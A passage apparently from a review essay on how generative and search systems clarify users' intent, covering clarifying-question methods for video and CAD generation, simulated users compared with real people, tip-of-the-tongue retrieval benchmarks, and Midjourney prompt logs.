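Questions may be more valuable for video, because each failed attempt takes longer. *ProactGen* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its questions on a rough draft of the video the user would otherwise get, made with 8 denoising steps instead of the final version's 20. The draft's details are blurry, but it shows the subject, layout and camera movement. The model that asks the questions looks at eight frames of the draft, which the user doesn't need to see.

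In one test, the prompt described a man who "speaks into microphones" with another man partly visible. The draft video showed him alone, holding a single microphone. The questioning model asked how many microphones there were and what the second man was wearing, and the video made with the answers showed an interview instead of a monologue. A belief graph built from the text could have missed the draft's errors, because it doesn't show what the video model will do with the prompt.

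The researchers trained the questioning model by rewarding it when the final video resembled a target video, and had a simulated user answer in at most ten words. They then compared the model with other methods on 500 new videos. Similarity is again based on DreamSim, averaged over matched frames.

| | Similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.658 | 7 |
| Four rounds of automatic rewriting | 0.669 | 55 |
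| Hahn's method, 15 questions | 0.668 | 242 |
| ProactGen, one round of five questions | 0.678 | 16 |

ProactGen improved similarity by 0.020, which is 1.8 times the gain from rewriting. Four rounds raised similarity to 0.692 in about 42 seconds. These changes are small on the similarity scale, and the video model's output sometimes didn't reflect a correct answer.

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and the draft seems to have contributed little. An untrained questioner that saw only the text reached 0.672, and a trained one without a draft reached 0.675 in 11 seconds. Adding the draft raised the trained questioner's score to 0.678, a difference small enough to be chance. The draft slightly lowered the untrained questioner's score, apparently because the model asked about flaws in the draft instead of what the user wanted. There is stronger evidence that training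 and drafts work better together, since training raised the score by 0.010 with a draft and 0.003 without one.

The timings would also be different with people, because Wang and colleagues counted the few seconds that their simulated user took to respond. At the 46 seconds per answer that M R and colleagues measured, five questions would take nearly four minutes. Short answers would be quicker, but the three seconds saved by a rough draft would still hardly matter for a clip that takes seven seconds to generate. Drafts might matter more for longer videos. One setting took about 90 seconds per video, so a rough draft would save much more time there.

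### Missing dimensions in computer-aided design

In computer-aided design, a missing detail can make the result useless, because a machine part with a hole of the wrong radius may look fine but not fit. *Clarify Before You Draw* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ProCAD, a system for descriptions that leave out a dimension or give two conflicting values for it.

One model, the clarifier, checks the description. It either accepts the description or asks all its questions in a single message and then writes a corrected version. A second model turns the accepted or corrected description into a program that draws the part. The researchers trained the clarifier to imitate examples in which another language model had damaged a complete description and supplied the right questions and answers.

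The table gives results for 2,469 descriptions, about half of them damaged. The last two rows use the same drawing model. Errors are Chamfer distances multiplied by 1,000. Chamfer distance is based on how far points on one shape lie from the nearest points on the other.

| | Mean distance | Median distance | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, no questions | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
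| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as clarifier | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD clarifier | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Both clarifiers had the same median, so they did equally well on a typical part. ProCAD's mean was lower because it avoided the occasional very bad result. The test also favours clarification, because the researchers kept a damaged description only if it made the drawing model's error at least ten times larger. Ordinary omissions may do less harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and later models have surpassed it.

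Yuan and colleagues also tested ProCAD with people on 100 examples. Annotators who had the exact description and a picture of the part rewrote the description to make it ambiguous, then answered the clarifier's questions. ProCAD again did best, with a mean distance of 1.28 compared with 9.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But 12.2% of its programs were invalid, and experts rated its questions 0.76 out of 1 for efficiency, lower than the 0.97 a language model had given in the simulated test.

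As in the study by M R and colleagues, the trained questioner kept its lead when tested with people, but its results were weaker. The annotators probably left things out in less regular ways than those it had learned from. They also had the right dimensions in front of them, whereas an engineer at an early stage may not have decided on a radius yet.

### When to stop asking

A clarifier for machine parts can stop asking questions once the description contains every dimension and no contradictions, but a description like "a breakfast plate" has no clear point at which it is complete. In the tests by Hahn and colleagues, two of the main scores levelled off or fell after about ten questions, though this result depends on how much information the captions contained.

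M R and colleagues let their assistant decide when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of twice the number of hidden facts. With a patient simulated user, the trained model asked on average nearly two fewer questions than there were hidden facts. A second version, trained with impatient users, asked almost five fewer. Depending on the setting, recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when the number of questions was fixed. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of questions, so the models apparently asked good questions but too few.

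This is unsurprising, because training never gave them practice in stopping. Both versions learned in conversations where they had to keep asking until the questions ran out or the user quit. The reward taught them what to ask, but their decision to stop still came from the original model, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) supports treating recognizing when to ask and asking a useful question as separate skills. Its training method gives one reward for asking when a request is ambiguous and another for how useful the question is. Without the first reward, the model missed many more ambiguous requests. Its questions also failed about twice as often, because it answered them itself or restated the request.

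To teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first, the researchers trained one version with impatient simulated users, who quit at a random point, after about two thirds of the questions on average. They then tested this version and one trained with patient users on impatient users, with a fixed number of questions. The version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden facts, and the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

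The equal weights may be part of the reason. If every fact brings the same reward, no fact is worth asking about first, and the best strategy is to get as many facts as possible from each question. Training with patient users already rewards that strategy. An assistant might learn to set priorities if the reward were smaller for the blue sky than for the horse and buggy, but M R and colleagues didn't train one that way.

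A system can also learn to ask too many questions if its reward doesn't penalize asking them. ProactGen could ask between one and five questions per video and always asked five. It lost points for invalid questions but not for taking up the user's time. Yuan and colleagues include the burden on the user in their stated goal, but they trained the clarifier on examples rather than directly on that goal.

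A penalty for each question, as in the rule by Dong and colleagues, would give an assistant a reason to stop asking, but the right penalty depends on the situation. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so a question on one task can delay help with another. An assistant may do better to look for the answer itself, or to do other work while it waits.

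The simplest solution is to let the user decide when to stop, as M R and colleagues did in their study with people. Participants stopped sooner with the trained model, and the researchers suspect this was because participants felt they had communicated enough. The data also fit the explanation that participants grew tired of long questions, which would mean that some stopped before they got the best result they could.

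To decide whether to keep answering questions, a user needs to see what the assistant would otherwise guess, and the belief graph could show her. If it listed a white plate and she wanted a blue one, she would know to keep going. She could stop once the remaining guesses looked fine. Hahn and colleagues asked people whether they would find such a graph helpful but didn't test whether it helps them stop at the right time.

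## Tests in which models play the user

The simulated users in the last section only answered questions. In other tests, a model does everything a user would do, including writing the first description, comparing each attempt with the target, asking for corrections and deciding when to stop. Researchers can run thousands of these tests for little money and change one part at a time, which is hard to do with people. But the results apply to people only if models describe, correct and judge roughly as people do.

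### Two describers and two generators

In the Image Reconstruction Game of Hakimov and colleagues, one model describes a target image it can see and another draws from the descriptions, for up to ten turns. The game is based on *CoDraw* (Kim, Kitaev and colleagues, 2019), in which people worked together to draw scenes with clip art.

The researchers used two describers, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, and two image generators, Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1.5. Each describer worked with each generator on the same targets, so readers can compare the effects of changing the describer and changing the generator. Each of the four pairs played 140 episodes, ten easy and ten hard for each of seven kinds of picture. The pictures were simple shapes, geometry diagrams, graphs of functions, line charts, bar charts, pie charts and photographs. With every correction, the generators also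 received their own previous picture, so they could edit it instead of starting again.

One target showed a few shapes on a teal-green background. The describer first asked for a triangle, a half circle and a "Pac-Man" slice pointing right. After seeing the drawing, it asked for a much smaller circle on the right, a slightly smaller triangle and, in place of the Pac-Man, a small pale lavender wedge near the lower centre-left. The generator redrew the picture, and the describer ended the episode with DONE. The describer had asked for the Pac-Man in its first message, so it seems to have been correcting its own description more than the generator's drawing.

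Three models judged how similar each final picture was to its target, from 0 to 10.

| Describer and generator | GPT-5.2's score | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score | Qwen3-VL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, GPT-Image | 6.69 | 6.66 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-VL, Gemini | 7.02 | 6.94 | 7.41 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-Image | 7.09 | 6.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini | 8.09 | 7.68 | 8.29 |

The scores only weakly support Hakimov and colleagues' conclusion that the describer mattered most for quality. On average, replacing Qwen3-VL with GPT-5.2 as the describer added 0.7 points by GPT-5.2's own scores, 0.4 by Claude's and 0.6 by Qwen3-VL's. Replacing GPT-Image with Gemini as the generator added 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 points, respectively. Claude was the only judge that didn't also play the game, and by its scores the generator mattered more. The clearest result is that the two replacements worked best together. By Claude's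 scores, the better describer added almost nothing with GPT-Image but 0.7 points with Gemini.

### When more turns help

The choice of generator affected later pictures more than the first. When GPT-5.2 gave the corrections, Gemini's last picture scored higher than its first in 30% of episodes and lower in 10%, while GPT-Image's scored higher in 18% and lower in 32%. Hakimov and colleagues attribute this difference to how well a generator can make a correction without losing what it has already got right. Chance also played a part. A bad generator would hurt a person's results less than it did in these tests, because a person can go back to an earlier picture.

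When Qwen3-VL played the user, 61% of episodes with Gemini and 76% with GPT-Image ended after a single turn, so the generator often had no chance to improve. Qwen3-VL mostly corrected colours and shapes, while GPT-5.2 also corrected labels and numbers.

The researchers also limited GPT-5.2 to shorter messages, with GPT-Image generating the pictures. The table compares the last picture's score with the first's.

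| Limit per message | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 64% | 10% |
| 50 tokens | 43% | 21% |
| 200 tokens | 18% | 32% |

When each message was limited to ten tokens, about the length of a short prompt, the first picture was so sparse that almost any correction improved it. The final pictures were still worse than those made with a limit of 200 tokens, which isn't surprising, since ten full messages of ten tokens contain half as much text as one full message of 200.

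A large improvement over several turns can simply mean that the first description was poor. Someone who types "a breakfast plate" has more to gain from corrections than the people in the study by M R and colleagues, who wrote detailed first prompts.

Graphs of functions and hard geometry diagrams were the most difficult targets. By GPT-5.2's scores, even the best pair got only 6.5 for hard graphs of functions, compared with 8.8 for hard bar charts. A describer can dictate the numbers and labels in a bar chart, but it has to put the shape of a curve into words. People would probably find curves hard too, but they can see at a glance that a curve is wrong, while the models sometimes missed such differences.

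Photographs are the closest of the seven kinds to what our user wants, and the best pair scored about 8 on them. That figure is rough because there were only 20 photographs per pair.

### Searching with a drawing of the query

Drawing a description can also help when the target already exists and the user only has to find it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenIR*, built a search system around this idea:

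1. The searcher describes the photograph she wants.
2. An image generator draws the description.
3. The system looks for the photographs most similar to the drawing.
4. The searcher compares the drawing with what she has in mind, changes her description and searches again.

The drawing shows the searcher how the system has understood her. In an example from ChatIR, an earlier system that asks the searcher questions, the target was a man on a motorcycle. The system asked whether he was wearing a hat, and the answer was no, which was true but left out that he was wearing a helmet. A drawing of a bareheaded man would have made the misunderstanding obvious.

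Yang and colleagues had the language model Gemma 3 play the searcher. In one search, the target image showed a man with a giraffe, and the first description led to a drawing with two giraffes. By the third round, the description mentioned "a giraffe head near a man's face". By the tenth, it included the man's glasses and orange shirt, and the giraffe lowering its head towards him.

The main test used 50,000 photographs, and a search counted as successful if the target was among the first ten results.

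| | First query | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenIR | 89.7% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| GenIR's descriptions, searched as text | 74.5% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| ChatIR | 60.6% | 65.3% | 72.1% | 73.6% |

Two other methods also used Gemma and reached about 92% after ten rounds. In one, Gemma asked and answered questions about the target. In the other, it saw the best photograph found so far and described how the target differed. On other collections, the second method stopped improving after two to four rounds. The researchers suspect reacting to a single photograph leads to smaller and smaller changes.

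The second row of the table suggests that GenIR's advantage comes from searching with a picture instead of words, rather than from visual feedback, as Yang and colleagues claim. GenIR's lead of 15 percentage points over a text search at the first query must come from the picture, because the searcher had not yet seen any drawing. After Gemma had looked at drawings for ten rounds, a text search using its descriptions found 92.3% of the targets, about the same as a text search that followed questions and answers.

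So the drawings clearly helped as search queries, but it's doubtful whether they were better feedback than questions. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, who tested blind rewriting, Yang and colleagues had no condition in which Gemma rewrote its description without feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from rewriting alone.

The drawings also take longer, at 16 seconds a round with the best generator, compared with 2 for questions and answers. The extra time may be worth it in a large or specialised collection. Among more than a million pictures of clothing, GenIR found 73% of the targets and the next best method found 50%.

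### A mental image on the screen

In the task that Yang and colleagues call mental image retrieval, Gemma received the target photograph at the start and again in every round, next to the new drawing, so its target was not a mental image. A person who had the photograph could search with it directly and wouldn't need to describe anything.

The 98% therefore applies to a searcher who remembers the picture perfectly. Someone trying to find a picture she saw last year may remember the giraffe but not the orange shirt, so she couldn't correct the system if it got the shirt wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people often start with a partial or fuzzy image, which may change as they search. People's requests for films whose titles they have forgotten are better evidence about this kind of search.

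In the only human check of the drawings, one person looked at 100 drawings from the ninth round alongside their targets and judged 86 useful for improving the description. The person didn't carry out any searches.

In the test on the 50,000 photographs, an older model had asked ChatIR's questions and people had answered them. When Gemma took over both roles, the success rate rose from about 74% to 92%. Gemma may have asked better questions or given fuller answers than people do. The experiment can't separate these effects, and only better questions would help a human user.

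### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) directly tested whether simulated users behave like people. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulated users deal with the same AI agent, using 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. For each task, the user read instructions about what the customer wanted, then chatted with the agent, which could look up and change orders.

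The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people as users, according to an automatic check of the final records. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people or play characters. The researchers think this was because those models had trouble following the instructions, not because they were more realistic.

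The simulated customers made the agent's work easier by volunteering more information and complaining less. In one task, the agent asked a customer who wanted to return an air purifier for a name and ZIP code. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o was polite in 49%.

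Models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 read the same conversations that people had taken part in, and its overall ratings were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. Its ratings were especially generous for how human the agent seemed, but slightly stricter than people's for whether the agent had completed the task.

To make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person, the researchers told it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, its overall resemblance to people instead fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Two groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. The model became less polite, which was more realistic, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people.

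The real gap may be wider than these figures. The people were also playing a role from written instructions, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people seemed to play their role badly, which may have removed some of the vaguer or less patient customers.

Picture tests may not have the same problem to the same degree. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond customer service. But a simulated user with a full caption can also give complete, orderly answers, and M R and colleagues' assistant gained far more with simulated users than with people.

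The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants did worse with simulated users trained on real conversations. It also cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated users imitated some demographic groups and dialects better than others. An average over all users could hide such differences. Flaws in simulated users can also affect training, because researchers who train assistants on simulated users still mostly rely on role-playing models, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

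### Models as judges

In the Image Reconstruction Game, models also took over the user's final task, judging the result. Hakimov and colleagues checked the models' judgments by having three of the paper's authors rate the pictures made by GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image.

GPT-5.2 agreed with people most closely, with a correlation of 0.56 between its similarity scores and theirs. When asked whether the first or the last picture was closer to the target, it agreed with people 60.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for Claude and 48.9% for Qwen3-VL. Guessing would give about 50%.

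The human raters didn't agree with each other much more than the model judges agreed with them. Two raters chose the same picture 65.2% of the time on average, and the correlation between their scores was 0.48. So the judges agreed poorly with people partly because the task is hard, since no outside rater, human or model, knows which details matter to the user.

The models also rated the pictures too high. For easy bar charts, people gave an average score of 6.0, while the three models' averages ranged from 7.4 to 8.6. For hard geometry diagrams, people averaged 4.4 and the models between 5.7 and 6.6. So an 8 from a model doesn't mean a person would call the picture a strong match.

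This matters less for comparing the four pairs, since all three judges agreed on the best and the worst, than for the claim that extra turns made GPT-Image's pictures worse, which depends on small changes within single episodes. If the judges' errors were random, they would produce about as many false improvements as false declines, so the difference between the two generators is probably real. But its size is uncertain, and people rated the pictures of only one pair.

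### People and their simulated twins

A simulated user could talk unrealistically and still make the same choices as a person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by simulating each of their participants. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a language model on several topics, without knowing which was which, and ranked the versions. One version had been adapted to that person's earlier ratings, and another to everyone's.

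GPT-4o played each person's twin, using that person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for how an AI should behave. In one condition, the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, the twin first held four conversations of its own.

Overall, the twins recovered people's preferences well. The four versions' popularity with twins correlated with their popularity with people at 0.99 in the first condition and 0.98 in the second. Each correlation is based on only four points, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the first condition, the twins also reversed the order of the top two versions, although people only slightly preferred one to the other.

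The twins were much worse at predicting what a particular person liked. The first column of the table shows how often a twin picked the same favourite as the person. The figure for people compares each person's ranking with their own separate ratings of the same conversations.

| | Same favourite | Ranked first-shown version best | Ranked last-shown version best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
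| Twins reading people's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Twins holding their own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The other two columns help explain how the twins could be right overall but wrong about individuals. The twins strongly favoured whichever version came first. The researchers shuffled the order each time, so this bias largely cancelled out over all the trials, but it could still decide any single ranking. A test that always showed the old system first would also get the wrong result overall.

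When the twins could choose the subject, they favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income. Only people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. The twins' conversations were also much more alike than people's. A simulated user that invents its own target instead of being given one would probably choose from a similarly narrow range.

The twins had a harder task than the simulated users in the picture tests, because they had to guess a person's preferences from a profile, whereas Gemma and GPT-5.2 received the exact target. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulation methods exist. But recovering a target always concerns one person, and a model that predicts which system most people will prefer may still be unable to predict whether our user would accept the plate on her screen.

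Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. Researchers would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. For GenIR, people would search for photographs they had seen earlier but could no longer look at.

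## Records of real requests and interviews with users

Someone who has forgotten a film's title can describe the film online and ask strangers to name it. These requests show how people describe something they really want to find, rather than a target a researcher chose for them. The person asking can usually recognize the right title when somebody suggests it, so solved requests also show which film they had in mind.

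Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, studied 1,000 solved requests from the website I Remember This Movie. They labelled each of the 8,030 sentences by what it was about and how it was phrased. Most described the film itself. Scenes appeared in 37% of sentences, objects in 27% and types of place in 18%. Quotations and music were much rarer, either because people remember pictures better than sounds or because sounds are harder to put into words.

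About 10% of sentences described the circumstances in which the writer saw the film, which a knowledgeable reader can use as clues. A film watched around the same time as *Hard Candy* probably came out around 2005, and one that the writer's parents made her turn off probably wasn't for children. People also listed failed searches, which rules out some candidates. Writers made a comparison in 3% of sentences, such as saying that a detective looked like Kevin Bacon, and expressed uncertainty in 35%.

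### How one wrong detail hides the answer

One request from the site described a clip the writer had seen on Facebook. It came from a black-and-white "charlie chaplin sort of movie" in which two people in a horse or mule costume run around, kick a few people who are "probably guards", and escape on a bicycle. The film was *Another Fine Mess*, which stars Laurel and Hardy.

A search that takes the comparison literally and keeps only Chaplin's films excludes the right one, *Another Fine Mess*, however well the costume and the bicycle fit. A system that allows for mistakes can still find it. Suppose people who saw a Chaplin film mention him nine times in ten, and people who saw *Another Fine Mess* do so one time in ten. The name favours a Chaplin film by 9 to 1. If the costume and the bicycle favour *Another Fine Mess* by 100 to 1, the combined evidence still favours it by about 11 to 1.

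Another writer remembered a film with Julia Stiles in it but recognized none of the titles in a list of her films. The writer may have misremembered the actress or read the right title without recognizing it. In either case, more searching under Stiles's name won't help.

Hagen and colleagues found false memories in 240 of 2,755 questions, or about 9%. The true share may be higher, because a false memory can prevent anyone from finding the answer, and without the answer it is hard to tell that the memory was false. Arguello and colleagues cite this work but did not label false memories themselves.

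Arguello and colleagues tested a standard search method, BM25, by running 339 of the requests against 69,132 film plots from Wikipedia. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The right film appeared in the first ten results for only 13% of requests.

Sentences in which the writer expressed uncertainty were useful. When the researchers deleted them from the 300 requests that contained them, the number of successful searches fell from 40 to 32. Deleting descriptions of circumstances raised the number from 27 to 31 out of 220. These differences are small, but they suggest that a search system shouldn't discard a detail just because the writer said "I think".

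### The TREC track

TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards institute. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine groups did on 622 requests. For each request, a system had to rank up to 1,000 of 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, placing the right article as high as possible.

Only 172 of the 622 requests came from I Remember This Movie. Language models wrote another 300, on subjects that included cheeses and types of cloud. NIST assessors wrote the remaining 150 after looking at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. If an assessor recognized the subject but couldn't recall its name, she described it, then saw its Wikipedia page and confirmed that it was the one she had meant. The assessors' requests therefore come from real failures of recall and have known answers, but the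 assessors weren't trying to remember these subjects until they saw the pictures.

A system scores 1 on a request if the right article comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it is missing from the list. The table gives averages for some of the systems.

| System | Score | Right article in list |
|---|---|---|
| Best system, from a group called SRCB | 0.682 | 91% |
| Best system from another group | 0.411 | 66% |
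| Keyword search after a language model shortened the request | 0.369 | 76% |
| Language model naming up to 20 titles | 0.296 | 35% |
| Keyword search without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.176 | 50% |
| Plain keyword search | 0.170 | 49% |

The best system did far better than keyword search, but it put the right article first for at most 63% of requests, because its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right article's rank) was 0.626.

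The requests from the film site were harder on average than the other two kinds, so an average over all 622 requests probably makes real searches look a little easier than they are. However, the systems ranked in much the same order on the requests written by language models as on the real ones, so the model-written requests seem good enough for comparing systems.

Some systems may have been trained on the answers. The film requests date from 2013 to 2018 and were on a public website. Only two groups said they were certain that none of their entries had been trained on test data. Groups that build on other companies' language models often can't check this.

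### Rewriting the request and guessing the answer

NIST's *Runs* describes how each system worked. SRCB's best one used language models at nearly every step:

1. DeepSeek-V3 turned the request into a list of cues.
2. A search based on embeddings looked for articles with a similar meaning, and another model reordered the top 2,000.
3. DeepSeek-R1 read the request and suggested up to ten titles from its own knowledge.
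4. DeepSeek-V3 reordered the leading candidates, including those suggestions. For films, GPT-5 then compared the top four.

The suggested titles helped only a little. An earlier SRCB system without them scored 0.646, and one that added them scored 0.670. A language model can identify a well-known film from a few details, but the search also has to cover things the model has learned less about. In another group's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed up to 20 titles without searching, and the list included the right one for only 35% of requests.

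Rewriting made a bigger difference to plain keyword search. One group used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to delete unhelpful words from each request in five different ways, then ran a keyword search on each version and combined the results. This more than doubled the score, from 0.170 to 0.369. Some of the gain may come from combining five searches, but a smaller model used in the same way reached only 0.262, so the quality of the rewriting mattered. Deleting a fixed list of phrases such as "maybe" and "kind of" barely changed the score.

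*Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) also found that having a small language model rewrite each TREC request once improved the first search's success at finding the right article by 21% and the quality of the final top ten by 34%. The researchers told the model to add no new facts and to remove conversational filler and most expressions of doubt.

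Removing a user's expressions of doubt carries a risk that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues themselves illustrate. A user might write "I think the actor was Tom Hanks" when it was Bill Paxton. A search for "Tom Hanks" favours the wrong films, and once the rewriter has deleted "I think", later steps have no indication that the name may be wrong. A better rewriter would keep the name and mark it as uncertain.

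*Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (2025) reports less encouraging results from earlier research, in which rewriting such requests with language models did not produce good results. Both findings can be true, because a rewrite can double a very low score and still leave most searches without a good result.

### Assistants that search for themselves

An assistant with web access can check one clue at a time instead of ranking a fixed set of articles. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with a benchmark called BLUR. People were asked to describe something whose name they had struggled to recall, and then to find it. A second person tried to find it from the description alone.

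The final set has 573 questions. One asks for a 2017 book by a co-author of *Conversaciones para Triunfar*, with a snowman looking over mountains on the cover. About a quarter of the questions come with a picture, recording or other file.

The best system, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 56% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 answered 49% correctly without tools. Typing the question into a search engine gave the answer on the first page only 4% of the time. Some systems stopped once they found something that fitted part of the description. Others kept trying a website that had blocked them.

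People scored 98%, partly because CH-Wang and colleagues discarded any question that the second person failed if that person still didn't accept the answer after seeing how the writer had found it. The score covers only the remaining questions, which people answered with a browser and sometimes more than 20 minutes, so it may overstate how many such requests people can solve.

These systems are from 2024 and early 2025. In December 2025, Patronus AI's *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (BLUR) leaderboard still listed only the original systems, so BLUR scores are weak evidence of how well current assistants perform.

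*DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, lets the assistant ask questions. Another model stands in for the user's memory and answers only from a file containing a clue, nearly always a picture. GPT-5 found 67% of the answers on text-only questions, and 60% when questions with pictures were included. These scores aren't comparable with BLUR's, because the question writers could include deliberate errors and were encouraged to revise questions that GPT-5 could answer without the clue.

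In one case, the user wanted a film with an actor who had also played a man with amnesia in an action thriller. The clue was a picture of an astronaut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 queried the simulated memory for the film's title, cast and director, but this didn't help because the picture showed none of them. Its final answer was *Apollo 13*, but the correct film was *The Martian*.

A person could have rejected *Apollo 13* at once, but the simulated memory couldn't because it contained the picture but not the title. The test therefore leaves out the recognition that makes a wrong guess useful in real conversation. Claude also tended to fail more often on cases where it asked more questions. Li, Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to repeated, unproductive questions, but an assistant would also ask more questions on harder cases.

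### Requests that nobody solves

All these tests use requests with a known answer, but many real requests never get an answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a collection by Fröbe and colleagues of 1.28 million questions, of which only 47% had an identified answer. A system that solved 60% of the questions with identified answers would have an overall success rate between 28% and 81%, depending on how many of the others it could solve.

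The unsolved requests are probably harder on average, since they are more likely to be vague, to contain an error in an important detail or to describe something obscure. But some may have gone unsolved only because nobody who knew the answer read them.

### Midjourney prompts in 2023

A record of someone's prompts for a new picture doesn't include the target because, unlike a forgotten film, the picture doesn't exist yet. The person has no existing object to check the result against.

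The largest study of how such prompts change, *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), is from the early days of image generators. It uses prompts that people typed into a public Midjourney channel from January to March 2023. After cleaning, the dataset had 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users, grouped into 107,051 threads that were each meant to contain one user's attempts at one picture.

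Midjourney returned four small pictures per prompt, and a user could ask for a larger version of one. The researchers took such a request as a sign that the user was satisfied. Prompts that led to one averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the rest. They also contained more of what the researchers call magic words, such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description but are reputed to improve the picture.

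The same differences appeared within threads. Over the first ten prompts, people's descriptions became longer and more complex, with more repeated words and more magic words. The later prompts were also more predictable to a language model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may have noticed what they had left out, which would explain the extra length, or learned which wording Midjourney responded to, which would explain the magic words. The evidence supports both but doesn't show how much each contributed. People in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, who had a picture to match, also wrote longer prompts with a better model, so adding detail is at least a plausible part of the explanation.

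The trends across ten successive prompts come from unusually long threads. The average thread had 1.58 prompts, and only 645 threads, or 0.6% of the total, were long enough for the analysis. People who stop after one prompt may have got what they wanted, lost interest or decided that the system couldn't do it, and the log doesn't show which.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that threads whose prompts got longer had started with short prompts, while those whose prompts got shorter had started with long ones. They suggest that users were converging on a range of lengths that worked well. But the same pattern would appear if lengths varied at random, because an unusually short prompt is likely to be followed by a longer one, and an unusually long prompt by a shorter one.

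### A better description or a different goal

A user may change a prompt because she has found a better description, now wants something else, or has settled for less. In one Midjourney thread, a user asked for a logo of a walking tiger, then added a white background. In the third prompt, the user asked for a running tiger, and in the fourth, for one jumping and running with an open mouth, in gold and black.

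The user may have wanted the white background from the start. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish this from preferences that people discover only when they see a result, from details they leave to someone else's judgment, and from real indifference, where any background would do. A first prompt that doesn't mention the background is compatible with all four.

The change from walking to running looks more like a new goal, since it contradicts the first prompt. But the user may have pictured a tiger in motion all along and chosen the wrong word.

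In another thread, a user asked Midjourney for a cloaked man on a cliff looking at a nebula, then changed the nebula to a "blue and black star" and finally to a "blue and black planet". He may have had one image in mind throughout and been searching for the right word for it. He may also have changed his mind because he liked something in the second picture, or given up on the nebula because Midjourney drew it badly.

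The researchers' definition of a thread hides some of these changes. They started a new thread when the main subject changed completely, so a user who gave up on a cat and asked for a dinosaur would count as having finished one task and begun another. In practice, a program split the prompts based on how many words each shared with the one before. Smaller changes stayed in the thread, where they look like refinements. Three of the researchers agreed well when they split prompts by hand, but their agreement doesn't show what the users had in mind.

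The pictures could help explain why users edited their prompts. If Midjourney had already drawn a walking tiger as requested, the user who then typed "running" wasn't correcting the model, and her goal had probably changed or become clearer. If several pictures left out a detail she had asked for and she then removed it from the prompt, she had probably settled for a picture without it, though she might have decided that the picture looked better that way. Asking users briefly, as they edit, whether the last picture was wrong or they had changed their minds would give much better evidence.

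### People who know what they mean but can't find the word

Interviews can supply explanations that logs lack. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers users with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people with aphasia know what they want to say but can't find the word. One participant could speak only in phrases but reported no difficulty understanding speech.

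Eleven people took part. The researchers interviewed seven of them about their difficulties, designed four communication aids, and tried these out with eight people, including four of the interviewees. The sessions took place over Zoom, with a researcher operating the software.

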